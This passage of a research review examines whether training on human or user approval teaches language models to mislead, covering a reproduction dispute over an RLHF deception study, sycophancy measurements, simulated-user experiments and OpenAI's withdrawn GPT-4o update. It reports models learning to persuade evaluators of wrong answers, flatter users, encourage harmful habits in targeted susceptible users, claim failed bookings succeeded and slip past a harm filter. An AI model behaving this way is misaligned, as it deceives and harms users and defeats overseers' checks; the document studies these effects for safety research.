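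When they ran the original code on the reading task, their trained models answered about 98% of the questions with a single letter, A or B depending on the model. Even the published pre-RLHF model answered B 88.5% of the time, which the original team hadn't known.

Chandna and colleagues found a likely cause in how the code prepared the stories. Llama-2-7B accepts at most 4,096 tokens, so the longer stories had to be shortened, but the code cut the text to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of an average passage. They had GPT-4o, a much stronger model, compare the full and shortened stories. It judged that 88.6% of the shortened stories in the training set, and 86.4% in the validation set, no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The test was strict, because the shortened story had to identify the right answer unambiguously. GPT-4o also made mistakes, though it answered 95%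 and 92% of the questions correctly when given the full stories.

During RLHF, the reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the policy's response, but not the story, so they couldn't distinguish real quotations from invented ones. The task-specific reward model had also been trained without the stories. The human evaluators who later judged the answers had access to the stories.

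With so little information, the policy's best option on most questions was to pick a letter and argue for it. In effect, the training rewarded it for arguing well for an answer chosen almost regardless of the evidence. Chandna and colleagues argue that anyone preparing a real RLHF system would treat both problems as serious bugs.

The control run trained on true correctness complicates this argument a little. Wen and colleagues report that accuracy improved in that run, which presumably used the same shortened stories. If so, the policy could learn to answer correctly somewhat more often when rewarded for it. That doesn't make the approval-based rewards any more realistic, since they still couldn't be based on checking an answer against the story.

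### The rerun with full stories

Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original training result with the general reward. The reward model's scores rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the full stories to both the policy and the reward model, switching to Llama-3.1-8B because it could take in longer texts. They also changed the prompts to make the policy reason before answering, whereas the original policy had answered first and then justified its answer. In the reward model's new prompt, they instructed it to distrust any quotation that didn't match the story exactly.

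| Run with the general reward | Policy | Stories | Accuracy before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | Llama-2-7B, answers first | Cut short for the policy, absent for the reward model | About 52%, about 50% |
| All changes | Llama-3.1-8B, reasons first | Complete for both | 49%, 72% |
| New model and prompts only | Llama-3.1-8B, reasons first | As in the original | Stayed close to guessing |

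With all the changes in place, RLHF made the policy much more accurate. The last two rows have the same model and style of prompt, which shows that the full stories made most of the difference.

The run with only the new model and prompts is harder to interpret. Accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy disappeared. Changing the model and prompts was therefore enough to remove the pattern, even with the shortened stories. Chandna and colleagues didn't test these two changes separately, so nobody knows which one mattered. They also write that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking in the original simulation, but this run contradicts that, since the same information was missing and the pattern didn't appear. The missing information may still have been necessary for the effect without being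 sufficient.

Their definition of reward hacking is also narrower than the original concern, because it requires accuracy to fall while reward rises. In the original experiment with the general reward, accuracy fell by less than two points, but how often people believed wrong answers changed much more. A policy can become more persuasive even if its accuracy stays near 50%.

The rerun included no human evaluators, so it can't show whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. But accuracy rose enough that the gap probably narrowed. Before RLHF, the new model's accuracy was 49%. If people had accepted 46.7% of its wrong answers, the pre-RLHF rate in the original experiment, about 24% of all its answers would have been wrong but approved. After RLHF, only 28% of its answers were wrong, so the gap could have widened only if people accepted more than about 85% of them. The highest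 rate that Wen and colleagues measured was 70.2%, which would give a gap of about 20%. This is only a rough guide, because these acceptance rates come from a different model.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three cases. Each run took about three days on eight high-end graphics processors, and they had to queue for them. They didn't retrain a model with the task-specific reward, but they see no reason it would avoid the same problems, since that reward model had no access to the stories.

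### The programming result

The critics found weaker versions of the same problem in the programming task. The experiment's code cut off problem descriptions after 384 tokens, which shortened roughly a third of them. It also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, too few for some of the sample solutions.

These limits could be another explanation for the hard-to-read programs. A model that loses reward whenever its program is cut off may learn to write dense code, which is harder for people to check. But Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the RLHF training for this task, and they would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the result.

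The programming reward was also more closely tied to the task. It ran each program on two real tests, so a program had to do something right to get any reward. A developer without a complete set of tests might well use a reward like this. Dense code also doesn't explain why wrong programs passed the tests that evaluators wrote, but training on easy tests does, as the original researchers had proposed. For these reasons, the programming result seems more reliable than the reading results, even though it comes from only ten evaluators.

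### Flawed by design or by accident

The original researchers disputed that these features were bugs. They replied that the experiment was a "model organism", a system built to exhibit a problem so that researchers can study it, and that they had included flawed supervision deliberately. They had never told the model to deceive anyone, trained it on examples of deception or rewarded deception as such. They argued that using a reward a model can exploit doesn't mean researchers intended the model to mislead people, because by that standard, training on any human preference model would also count as intending to mislead.

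They also defended the setup as realistic. Reinforcement learning software often shortens long texts, and while the leading AI companies may have enough computing power to avoid this, many others don't. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. Earlier studies of debate on QuALITY had also used judges who couldn't read the passage.

Time pressure limits what a person can check. A passage of 5,000 tokens has nearly 4,000 words, several times what most people can read in three minutes. But even a hurried evaluator can search the passage for a quotation, which a reward model can't do without the passage. The critics point out that the judges in the earlier studies had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations and, in some versions, an opponent arguing for the other answer. The reward model in this experiment had neither.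 The evaluators' time limit also doesn't explain why the policy lost most of the story.

The critics say the original paper never mentioned these choices. They are right about the shortened stories. An appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it, so a reader could easily assume the list was abbreviated.

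Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "unintended" for two different claims. The first is that nobody wanted the model to mislead people, which the reply defends successfully. The second, which the paper makes repeatedly, is that the behaviour arose from standard training practices. The code undermines the second claim for the reading task, because a developer who wanted correct answers would normally give the model the text it has to answer questions about. The original researchers conceded that intention is a matter of degree and that people can reasonably disagree about where to draw the line.

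Fluri has since co-authored *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which argues that many studies of human-like misbehaviour in AI are too weak to support critical safety decisions.

### What remains of the finding

No one appears to have repeated the human part of the experiment with the problems fixed. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides related evidence from a simulated marketplace, where it examined how often people made poor decisions after talking to an AI assistant. The researchers used a regression to estimate the harm associated with each of four kinds of misleading language. Before RLHF, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with selected true statements) did similar harm. After RLHF, paltering became more harmful, weasel words became less misleading, and empty rhetoric showed no significant change.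 This supports the view that RLHF can change how a model misleads people, but the task and measure are too different for the study to count as a replication.

The bugs don't invalidate the human evaluations in the original experiment. Evaluators who could read the passage, and who were paid more for being right, accepted far more wrong answers from the model after RLHF than before. Training against a reward model that couldn't check its claims had made this small model better at persuading them. Real people therefore shared some of the weaknesses the model had learned to exploit, which is what the original researchers had set out to test.

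The reading results can no longer be used to estimate how often this happens in well-run RLHF, because the increases of about 24 points in the false positive rate came from a setup that made correct answers hard to find and did not penalize invented evidence. The critics accept that training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead. They note that this has happened in real products trained on users' ratings, but they distinguish those ratings from the judgements of hired evaluators.

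The original experiment and the rerun fit the condition that misleading answers must be easier to find than correct ones. In the original task, the policy usually couldn't work out the answer and the reward model couldn't check it, so persuasion was the main way to earn reward. With the full story, the policy could often find the right answer, and accuracy rose. The original conditions may be unusual for a reading test, but developers will face something like them whenever they train a model on problems that neither it nor its evaluators can reliably solve. But shortening a story is a crude way to create such a problem, and a model that lacks the text it needs may behave differently from one that lacks the skill.

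Neither team varied how accurately the policy modelled its evaluators. Wen and colleagues changed the reward, and Chandna and colleagues changed the information available, the model and the prompts. Llama-3.1-8B may well predict people better than Llama-2-7B does, but it is also better at reading, and either ability could explain its results. The dispute is therefore mainly about how pressure for approval affects a policy. To isolate human modelling, researchers could keep the model, the task and the reward the same, give only some policies a record of their evaluators' past verdicts, and compare how many of each policy's wrong answers the evaluators accept.

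## What models learn when users' own approval is the reward

Wen and colleagues gave the evaluators in their reading task the passage and paid them more for correct verdicts. A chatbot user who presses the thumbs-up button usually has neither advantage. She may have asked because she didn't know the answer, and the answer may flatter her. Nobody pays her to check it, and she may rate it long before she finds out whether the advice was any good.

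Developers still have good reasons to train on users' ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that these ratings are free, could allow continuous training, and reflect the satisfaction companies want to increase. They can also help a model adapt to individual users.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained to predict when users will give an answer a "Love Reaction". Across ten past updates to a chatbot, the predicted rate of these reactions correlated with the actual rate at 0.95. But the paper warns against using the reward model alone, because it mainly captures positive tone. The model could predict how much users would love an update without measuring whether the answers were correct.

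Users also reveal more about themselves than annotators do. A policy usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tactics that work on annotators on average. A user describes her situation, opinions and worries, and then rates the reply. Williams and colleagues note that this difference disappears when annotators chat with the model themselves, because their messages give the policy similar clues.

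### Agreement in preference data

Sycophancy was the first sign that human approval might reward agreement over truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user responded to a correct answer with "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

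The researchers examined 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of crowdworkers' choices, to find out whether human preferences encouraged this. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive they were and whether they matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model based on these features predicted the crowdworker's choice correctly for 71.3% of pairs not used to fit it. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

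Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 common misconceptions and compared three replies to a user who stated one. The first only corrected the user, the second also explained the correction, and the third was sycophantic, agreeing persuasively with the misconception. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply higher than the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions, probably in large part because the bare corrections were short and unhelpful. The explained corrections usually scored higher than the sycophantic replies, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time.

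Crowdworkers also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. They couldn't look anything up and didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so the experiment measured whether a persuasive falsehood could fool people without the added appeal of telling them they were right.

Picking the answer that the reward model scored highest, out of up to 32, reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy the researchers measured, while reinforcement learning against the reward model increased some kinds. In a harder test, they drew 4,096 replies per misconception from a model instructed to be sycophantic and kept the one with the highest score. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the replies selected using Claude 2's reward model were sycophantic. A judge that always preferred truthful replies would have reduced this to about 25%, so the reward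 model often scored a sycophantic reply above a truthful one.

### What later measurements changed

An answer that matches the user's beliefs isn't sycophantic if she is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer supported it. They applied this method to three datasets of human choices. Each percentage below is the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

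| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement was weak, and in all three datasets the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference was for agreeing with users who were right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as a mistaken view of their own part in a quarrel, Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured agreement, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured disagreement. High stakes raised the preference for agreement from 7.8% to 16.3% in Chatbot Arena but lowered it from 12.5% to 2.9% in HH-RLHF.

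These results fit the idea that people are more lenient towards flattery when they are the ones being flattered. They don't establish it, because the datasets also differ in their questions, the models that produced the answers, and the instructions given to the people choosing.

Replacing people with an automated judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, including empathy and social harmony, that they expected to make a judge favour sycophancy. A language model turned the values into scoring rules, which the researchers used to train a small model. Training with rules that emphasised these values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than training with rules that played them down. Emphasising randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

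Sycophancy may also have little to do with approval. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured it at each stage of training in three open models with three to eight billion parameters. Once the models had learned to imitate example answers, their scores on three sycophancy tests were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

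This is evidence that preference training did not cause most of the sycophancy in these models. However, many of the example answers came from other AI models that had already gone through preference training and may have passed on sycophancy they learned from it. Yang and colleagues also found that in all three models' preference data, the chosen answers activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy more than the rejected answers did. The data therefore pushed towards sycophancy even where the models' scores hardly changed.

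### Training a chatbot on simulated users

Preference datasets show what people have rewarded, but not what a policy would learn if it kept talking to users and training on their reactions. Williams and colleagues simulated that process. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. In most settings, a second copy of the same model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In one setting, GPT-4o-mini rated the replies instead because Llama wasn't realistic enough.

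After each round of conversations, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth as if users had given them a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as if users had given them a thumbs-down. They trained the policy on both groups with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which uses separate good and bad examples and doesn't need two answers to the same prompt. They then ran new conversations with the updated policy and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. The researchers used about 128,000 different openings across four kinds of conversation.

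| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem, as in therapy | Support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit, including theft and violence |
| Booking a flight, hotel or event | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
| Deciding whether to try something risky | A pleasant experience after trying it | Leave out the risks |
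| Asking about politics | Agreement | Agree with even the most extreme views |

The policy learned these behaviours within a few rounds, although its safety training had discouraged them and it could find them only through random variation in its own replies. In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling habit wondered about taking medicines from work to sell, and the trained chatbot called it a temporary loan. Training three sizes of another model, Gemma-2, also substantially increased harmful behaviour.

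The booking examples are the closest example of a gap between approval and correctness. The user was pleased to hear that she had a ticket because she couldn't see the booking tool's error message. In the therapy conversations, the user could read everything the chatbot wrote. She approved of its advice because it suited what she wanted at that moment, and more information about the chatbot's actions would not have changed her rating.

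### Finding the users on whom it works

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for the therapy conversations because many people would prefer an honest answer, so they split the users into two groups. Susceptible users rewarded encouragement of their harmful habits, and the others rewarded responsible advice. The policy also received notes describing the susceptible users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

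Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the policy learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers saw little sign of the effect fading when they tried smaller groups. When they showed the trained model two users who differed only in their character traits, it encouraged one and advised the other responsibly.

This tests the main argument more closely than the experiments on hired evaluators, because the policy's reward depended on predicting how a particular person would react. As in Cotra's argument, a policy that can tell people apart can limit a tactic to the people it works on. This matters most when such people are rare. Suppose susceptible users rate encouragement of a harmful habit 1 point higher than responsible advice, and everyone else rates it 1 point lower. If 2% of users are susceptible and the policy can't tell who they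 are, encouraging everyone lowers its average reward by 0.96 points per conversation, so it does best by giving everyone responsible advice. Once it can recognise the susceptible users, it can encourage only them, gaining a point in 2% of conversations and losing nothing in the rest. If most users were susceptible, it wouldn't need to recognise them, because encouraging everyone would already earn more than responsible advice.

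The researchers then varied the clues, using equal numbers of susceptible and other users. In one version, the only difference in the notes was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The policy learned whom to encourage even faster than when the notes called people gullible, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. It had no prior information that people who liked red were easier to please, so it must have learned this from the ratings. Removing its general knowledge of psychology therefore wouldn't have removed this rule.

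In another version, both groups began with identical messages, and the policy had to work out during the conversation who was susceptible. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. With less information, it missed some susceptible users and used the tactic on some people who disliked it. Williams and colleagues expect these figures to change with the share of susceptible users, but didn't test this.

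The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, although it hadn't done so in training. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and often expressed a willingness to manipulate her for her own benefit. The researchers caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Training on the ratings had led the model to treat people differently, but the experiment can't show whether it intended to manipulate anyone.

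### Safeguards that helped and backfired

Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to prevent the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when they made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's results on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so a developer relying on these tests would have thought the safeguard had worked.

Those tests were poor at finding the problem anyway. Models trained entirely on susceptible users often scored no worse than the original model, and the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same. The test questions didn't come from people like the susceptible users, so they didn't prompt the behavior the model showed with those users. Williams and colleagues conclude that developers need to inspect conversations like those used in training, which outsiders usually can't do.

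Their other safeguard was a filter that used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it classified as harmful before the policy could learn from them. The researchers tried filtering with a simple instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case.

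In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught most of the seriously harmful replies, but the policy learned to produce them anyway from the borderline cases that got through. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the policy from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The policy instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to travel in bad weather. The filter missed many of these attempts, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive. The policy had learned to satisfy the filter as a second evaluator alongside the user.

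Williams and colleagues used only simulated users and designed them to reward harmful replies. Their results show what training can do if such users exist, but not how many there are or how often a commercial chatbot would learn to exploit them. Some of the situations were also artificial, since the booking tool always failed and users who took a risk always had a good experience. The simulated users may also have been unusually easy for the policy to predict, because in most settings they ran on the same model it had started from.

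The researchers reply that testing this on real people would be expensive and possibly unethical, and that the result with 2% of users makes the realism of the average user less important. This is a fair defence of the claim that targeting is possible, but real users' ratings are sparse and given for many reasons, so they may not be consistent enough for a policy to learn whom to target.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

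On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out a ChatGPT update to GPT-4o, trained partly on users' ratings. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several rewards at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company wrote that users' ratings sometimes favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards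 sycophancy. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update had relied too much on short-term feedback.

Before its release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small trial suggested that users liked the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

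The trial had the problem that Kumar and Garrabrant describe in their argument about audits. In its user trials, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and it had just trained the model on the same kind of rating in the update. Good results could therefore have come from better answers or from a model that had become better at winning approval. The expert testers' impressions were more independent evidence, since nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it had trained the model on them.

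The episode is the clearest real case of users' approval contributing to worse behaviour, but we can't tell from it how large that contribution was. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the ratings. It also didn't report that the model had learned to pick out susceptible users, and general flattery would be enough to explain the behaviour it described.

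### Whether people rate sycophantic answers higher

Later controlled studies have asked people to judge sycophantic and less sycophantic models directly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people imagined being in a dispute where users of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the other, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a less sycophantic chatbot over eight rounds.

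| Effect of the sycophantic AI | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. In the imagined dispute, people gave higher ratings to advice that contradicted the forum's verdict, so they preferred the advice that was worse by that standard. Nobody had judged the real conflicts independently, and some of those participants may have been in the right. Being personally involved didn't increase the effect on ratings, which was 9% in both experiments. This is some evidence that users aren't much easier to flatter than outside annotators, though the people in the first experiment were trying to see the dispute from the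 user's side.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. One put accuracy before agreement, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. On a test in which a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers, the accuracy-first version ended up with 81.9% correct, the one with no special instructions with 59.6%, and the most sycophantic with 8.7%.

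Two hundred people then each discussed topics such as the four-day working week with one of the versions. Average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.76 with the accurate version and 4.41 with the ordinary one. Participants also found the accurate version less respectful than any of the others and trusted it less than the ordinary one. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary version on any of these measures, perhaps because the ordinary version was already very agreeable.

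The topics these participants discussed had no correct answer, so they never rated a wrong one. The instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked how the accurate version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. If so, a more tactful version might have been both accurate and popular. In a separate study by Naveed and Fain, 198 people used the four versions to improve their emails, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ detectably.

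*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a pattern in everyday use that is consistent with the experiments. Users' ratings were more likely to be thumbs-up for conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user than for conversations overall. These conversations may differ from others in many ways, so the comparison can't show that the disempowering parts earned the ratings. It also covers only users' immediate reactions.

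### Changes since the withdrawal

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to its expert testers and to let some volunteers try certain models early. These measures add evidence that doesn't depend on ordinary users' ratings. They would work less well against the targeted behaviour that Williams and colleagues produced, unless the testers resembled the people being targeted.

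*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes changing the training itself. Its method prevents training on preferences from increasing a model's agreement with users' opinions, while otherwise keeping the model as close as possible to what ordinary training would produce. It would not remove sycophancy the model already had, which was most of the sycophancy in the models that Yang and colleagues studied.

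The problem seems to persist in GPT-5.4-mini, a later OpenAI model. In Naveed and Fain's tests, it agreed with users' stated opinions between 71.7% and 79.9% of the time without special instructions, where 50% would be neutral. They tested the model outside ChatGPT, so the figures don't show how ChatGPT itself behaves.

OpenAI also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would help when people eventually discover that an answer was wrong, as the shoppers did in the experiment by Liang and colleagues. It would help less with advice about a quarrel, because someone who was at fault may never learn it. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' studies were more willing to return to the AI that had taken their side, so rewarding long-term satisfaction could also favour siding with users.

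## Whether the gap grows with capability and knowledge of the person

If knowing people better makes approval-seeking AI more dangerous, systems should exploit their evaluators more as they improve. A system can get to know its evaluator better by becoming more capable in general, by receiving information about her, or by explicitly working out how she will score its answer. Researchers have studied all three, but most of their experiments had no human evaluators, and few measured anything close to the gap (the share of outputs that are wrong but approved).

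### Early experiments with more capable policies

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different sizes on nine slightly wrong rewards, each a plausible stand-in for the true one. The agents acted in simulations of road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19 and insulin treatment for diabetes, and in the Atari game Riverraid. The largest agents had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment.

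In one traffic simulation, the true goal was to keep journey times short, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller agents merged their car onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger agents stopped the car before it could merge, so the many more cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the people in the stopped car were stuck.

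In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as agents got larger. The fall was sudden in four of those cases, because agents above a certain size behaved quite differently. But in Riverraid, larger agents mostly flew better, which raised both the flawed reward and the true one.

Gao and colleagues found no such effect of size in language models. They optimised policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, then scored the results with a larger "gold" model used in place of human evaluators. Both policies' gold scores peaked after almost the same amount of change from the starting point, and the reward model overrated both by nearly the same amount, although the researchers had expected the larger policy to over-optimise faster. The larger policy gained less from training but wrote better answers overall.

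The experiments conflict less than they appear to. Gao and colleagues compared only two policies, one five times the size of the other. Both could presumably produce the padding or confident tone that a reward model overrates, whereas Pan and colleagues' smallest agents may have been unable to carry out the more complicated exploits.

Neither experiment measured how often people accept wrong answers. Pan and colleagues used formulas as rewards, so their agents had no evaluator to model, and the larger ones did more harm purely because they were more skilled. Similarly, a larger language model might mislead people more often because it writes better, even if it predicts their judgements no more accurately.

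### Newer results on model size

Some kinds of exploitation become less common in larger models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that smaller policies relied more than larger ones on simple features such as length. It studied methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

*SpecBench* (2026) found a similar trend in agents that write software. The agents could run one set of tests while they worked, and the researchers kept another set hidden. Both weak and strong models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger ones did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between the two scores shrank with capability, though it never reached zero.

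The visible tests in *SpecBench* accepted almost everything, so the gap was close to the error rate and narrowed as models made fewer errors. A more careful evaluator has a lower false positive rate, so a more capable model has room to raise it. *SpecBench* therefore provides little evidence about how the gap would change with such an evaluator.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers models that work with more than text, also found that larger models exploited flawed rewards less. The lowest rate of reward hacking in its comparison of model sizes and reward designs was still 11.9%, for a 32-billion-parameter model with an improved reward.

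The effect of policy size can also depend on the judge. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, using the choices of a 4-billion-parameter judge model that picked the better of two stories. A fixed 32-billion-parameter model, trained on Reddit users' votes, rated the stories independently. They compared a judge that gave only its verdict with one that wrote out its reasoning first. The reasoning judge agreed with the fixed model more often on stories written by people.

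With the verdict-only judge, larger policies reached higher ratings. With the reasoning judge, the largest policy reached the highest peak rating, but its rating began to fall after about 130 training steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end of the roughly 460 recorded steps.

Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may have found the reasoning judge's weaknesses sooner, but say that the ratings can't confirm this. They also trained the two judges by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not have caused the difference. The ratings came from a model rather than human readers. In one setting with the verdict-only judge, 94% of a highly rated policy's stories had the same opening line, and human readers might have rated them lower for this repetition.

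Studies of deception come closer to measuring how well models understand others, because deceiving someone involves representing their false beliefs. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a 2024 study by Hagendorff in which GPT-4 could carry out deception strategies, while an older GPT-3 model failed even in simple scenarios. In another study it describes, GPT-4 succeeded more often than smaller models at a game in which they played characters trying to get away with murder. But according to the review, larger size, memorised training data or methods such as RLHF could each explain the improvement. Comparing different models therefore can't isolate the effect of knowing more about people.

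### What a user profile changes

Researchers can avoid that problem by giving the same model more or less information about its user. Its weights stay the same, so any difference in its answers must come from the added text.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages. They wrote each message to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular invented person, and labelled its claim as invalid, contested or unverifiable. They measured how often each model agreed when it should have corrected or qualified the claim. Each model answered the messages without added context, and again with a one-paragraph profile, a long conversation or both placed before them.

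| Text added before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| The user's profile | +6.97 points |
| Someone else's profile | Little change |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation with the user | +3.53 points |
| The user's profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 points |
| A long conversation containing personal details, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
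| A long technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 points |

Adding the user's own profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Adding someone else's profile had almost no effect. Models also agreed inappropriately more often with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement than with those who seemed open to it (34.2% versus 14.0% without a profile). A policy that predicted users' reactions and chose responses to gain their approval would behave this way.

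This result is close to what the main argument predicts, but nobody rated the answers, so the experiment can't show whether the additional errors would have won approval. The profile may also have made some claims more believable. For example, a model that isn't trying to please the user might still defer to her claim about hospitals after learning that she is a nurse.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested models with information from real people. For two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot their everyday questions, averaging about 90 each. The researchers then gave five models either a student's conversations or a summary of them, like the memory profiles that commercial chatbots keep. The models advised on ten personal conflicts in which users of an online forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. The researchers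 counted an answer as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person had done anything wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
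| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The memory profiles had the largest effects, but they came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may have mattered more than the information in them. Some models also became more sycophantic after conversations with no personal details, with increases of 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The researchers also measured how well two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini, understood the students. Each model described a student's personality and political views, and the student rated the descriptions for accuracy. Models that described a student's personality more accurately were not significantly more sycophantic in their advice to that student. But with 38 students, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

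Accuracy did matter when the models explained political topics. Students rated, on a four-point scale, how closely each explanation matched their own views. Ratings were a quarter to half a point higher when the model had guessed the student's politics very accurately than when it couldn't guess them at all. Better knowledge of a person therefore went with more tailoring, but an explanation can match someone's politics and still be correct. This part of the study didn't measure errors or how often people accepted them.

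*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that much of a profile's effect has little to do with the person it describes. Of the cases in which personal context led to sycophancy, 57.8% involved questions where nearly any profile would have done the same, and only 5.5% involved questions where a quarter or fewer of the profiles had this effect. This seems to conflict with Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that someone else's profile made little difference. The results may differ because Bhattacharjee's team wrote each message with a particular person in mind.

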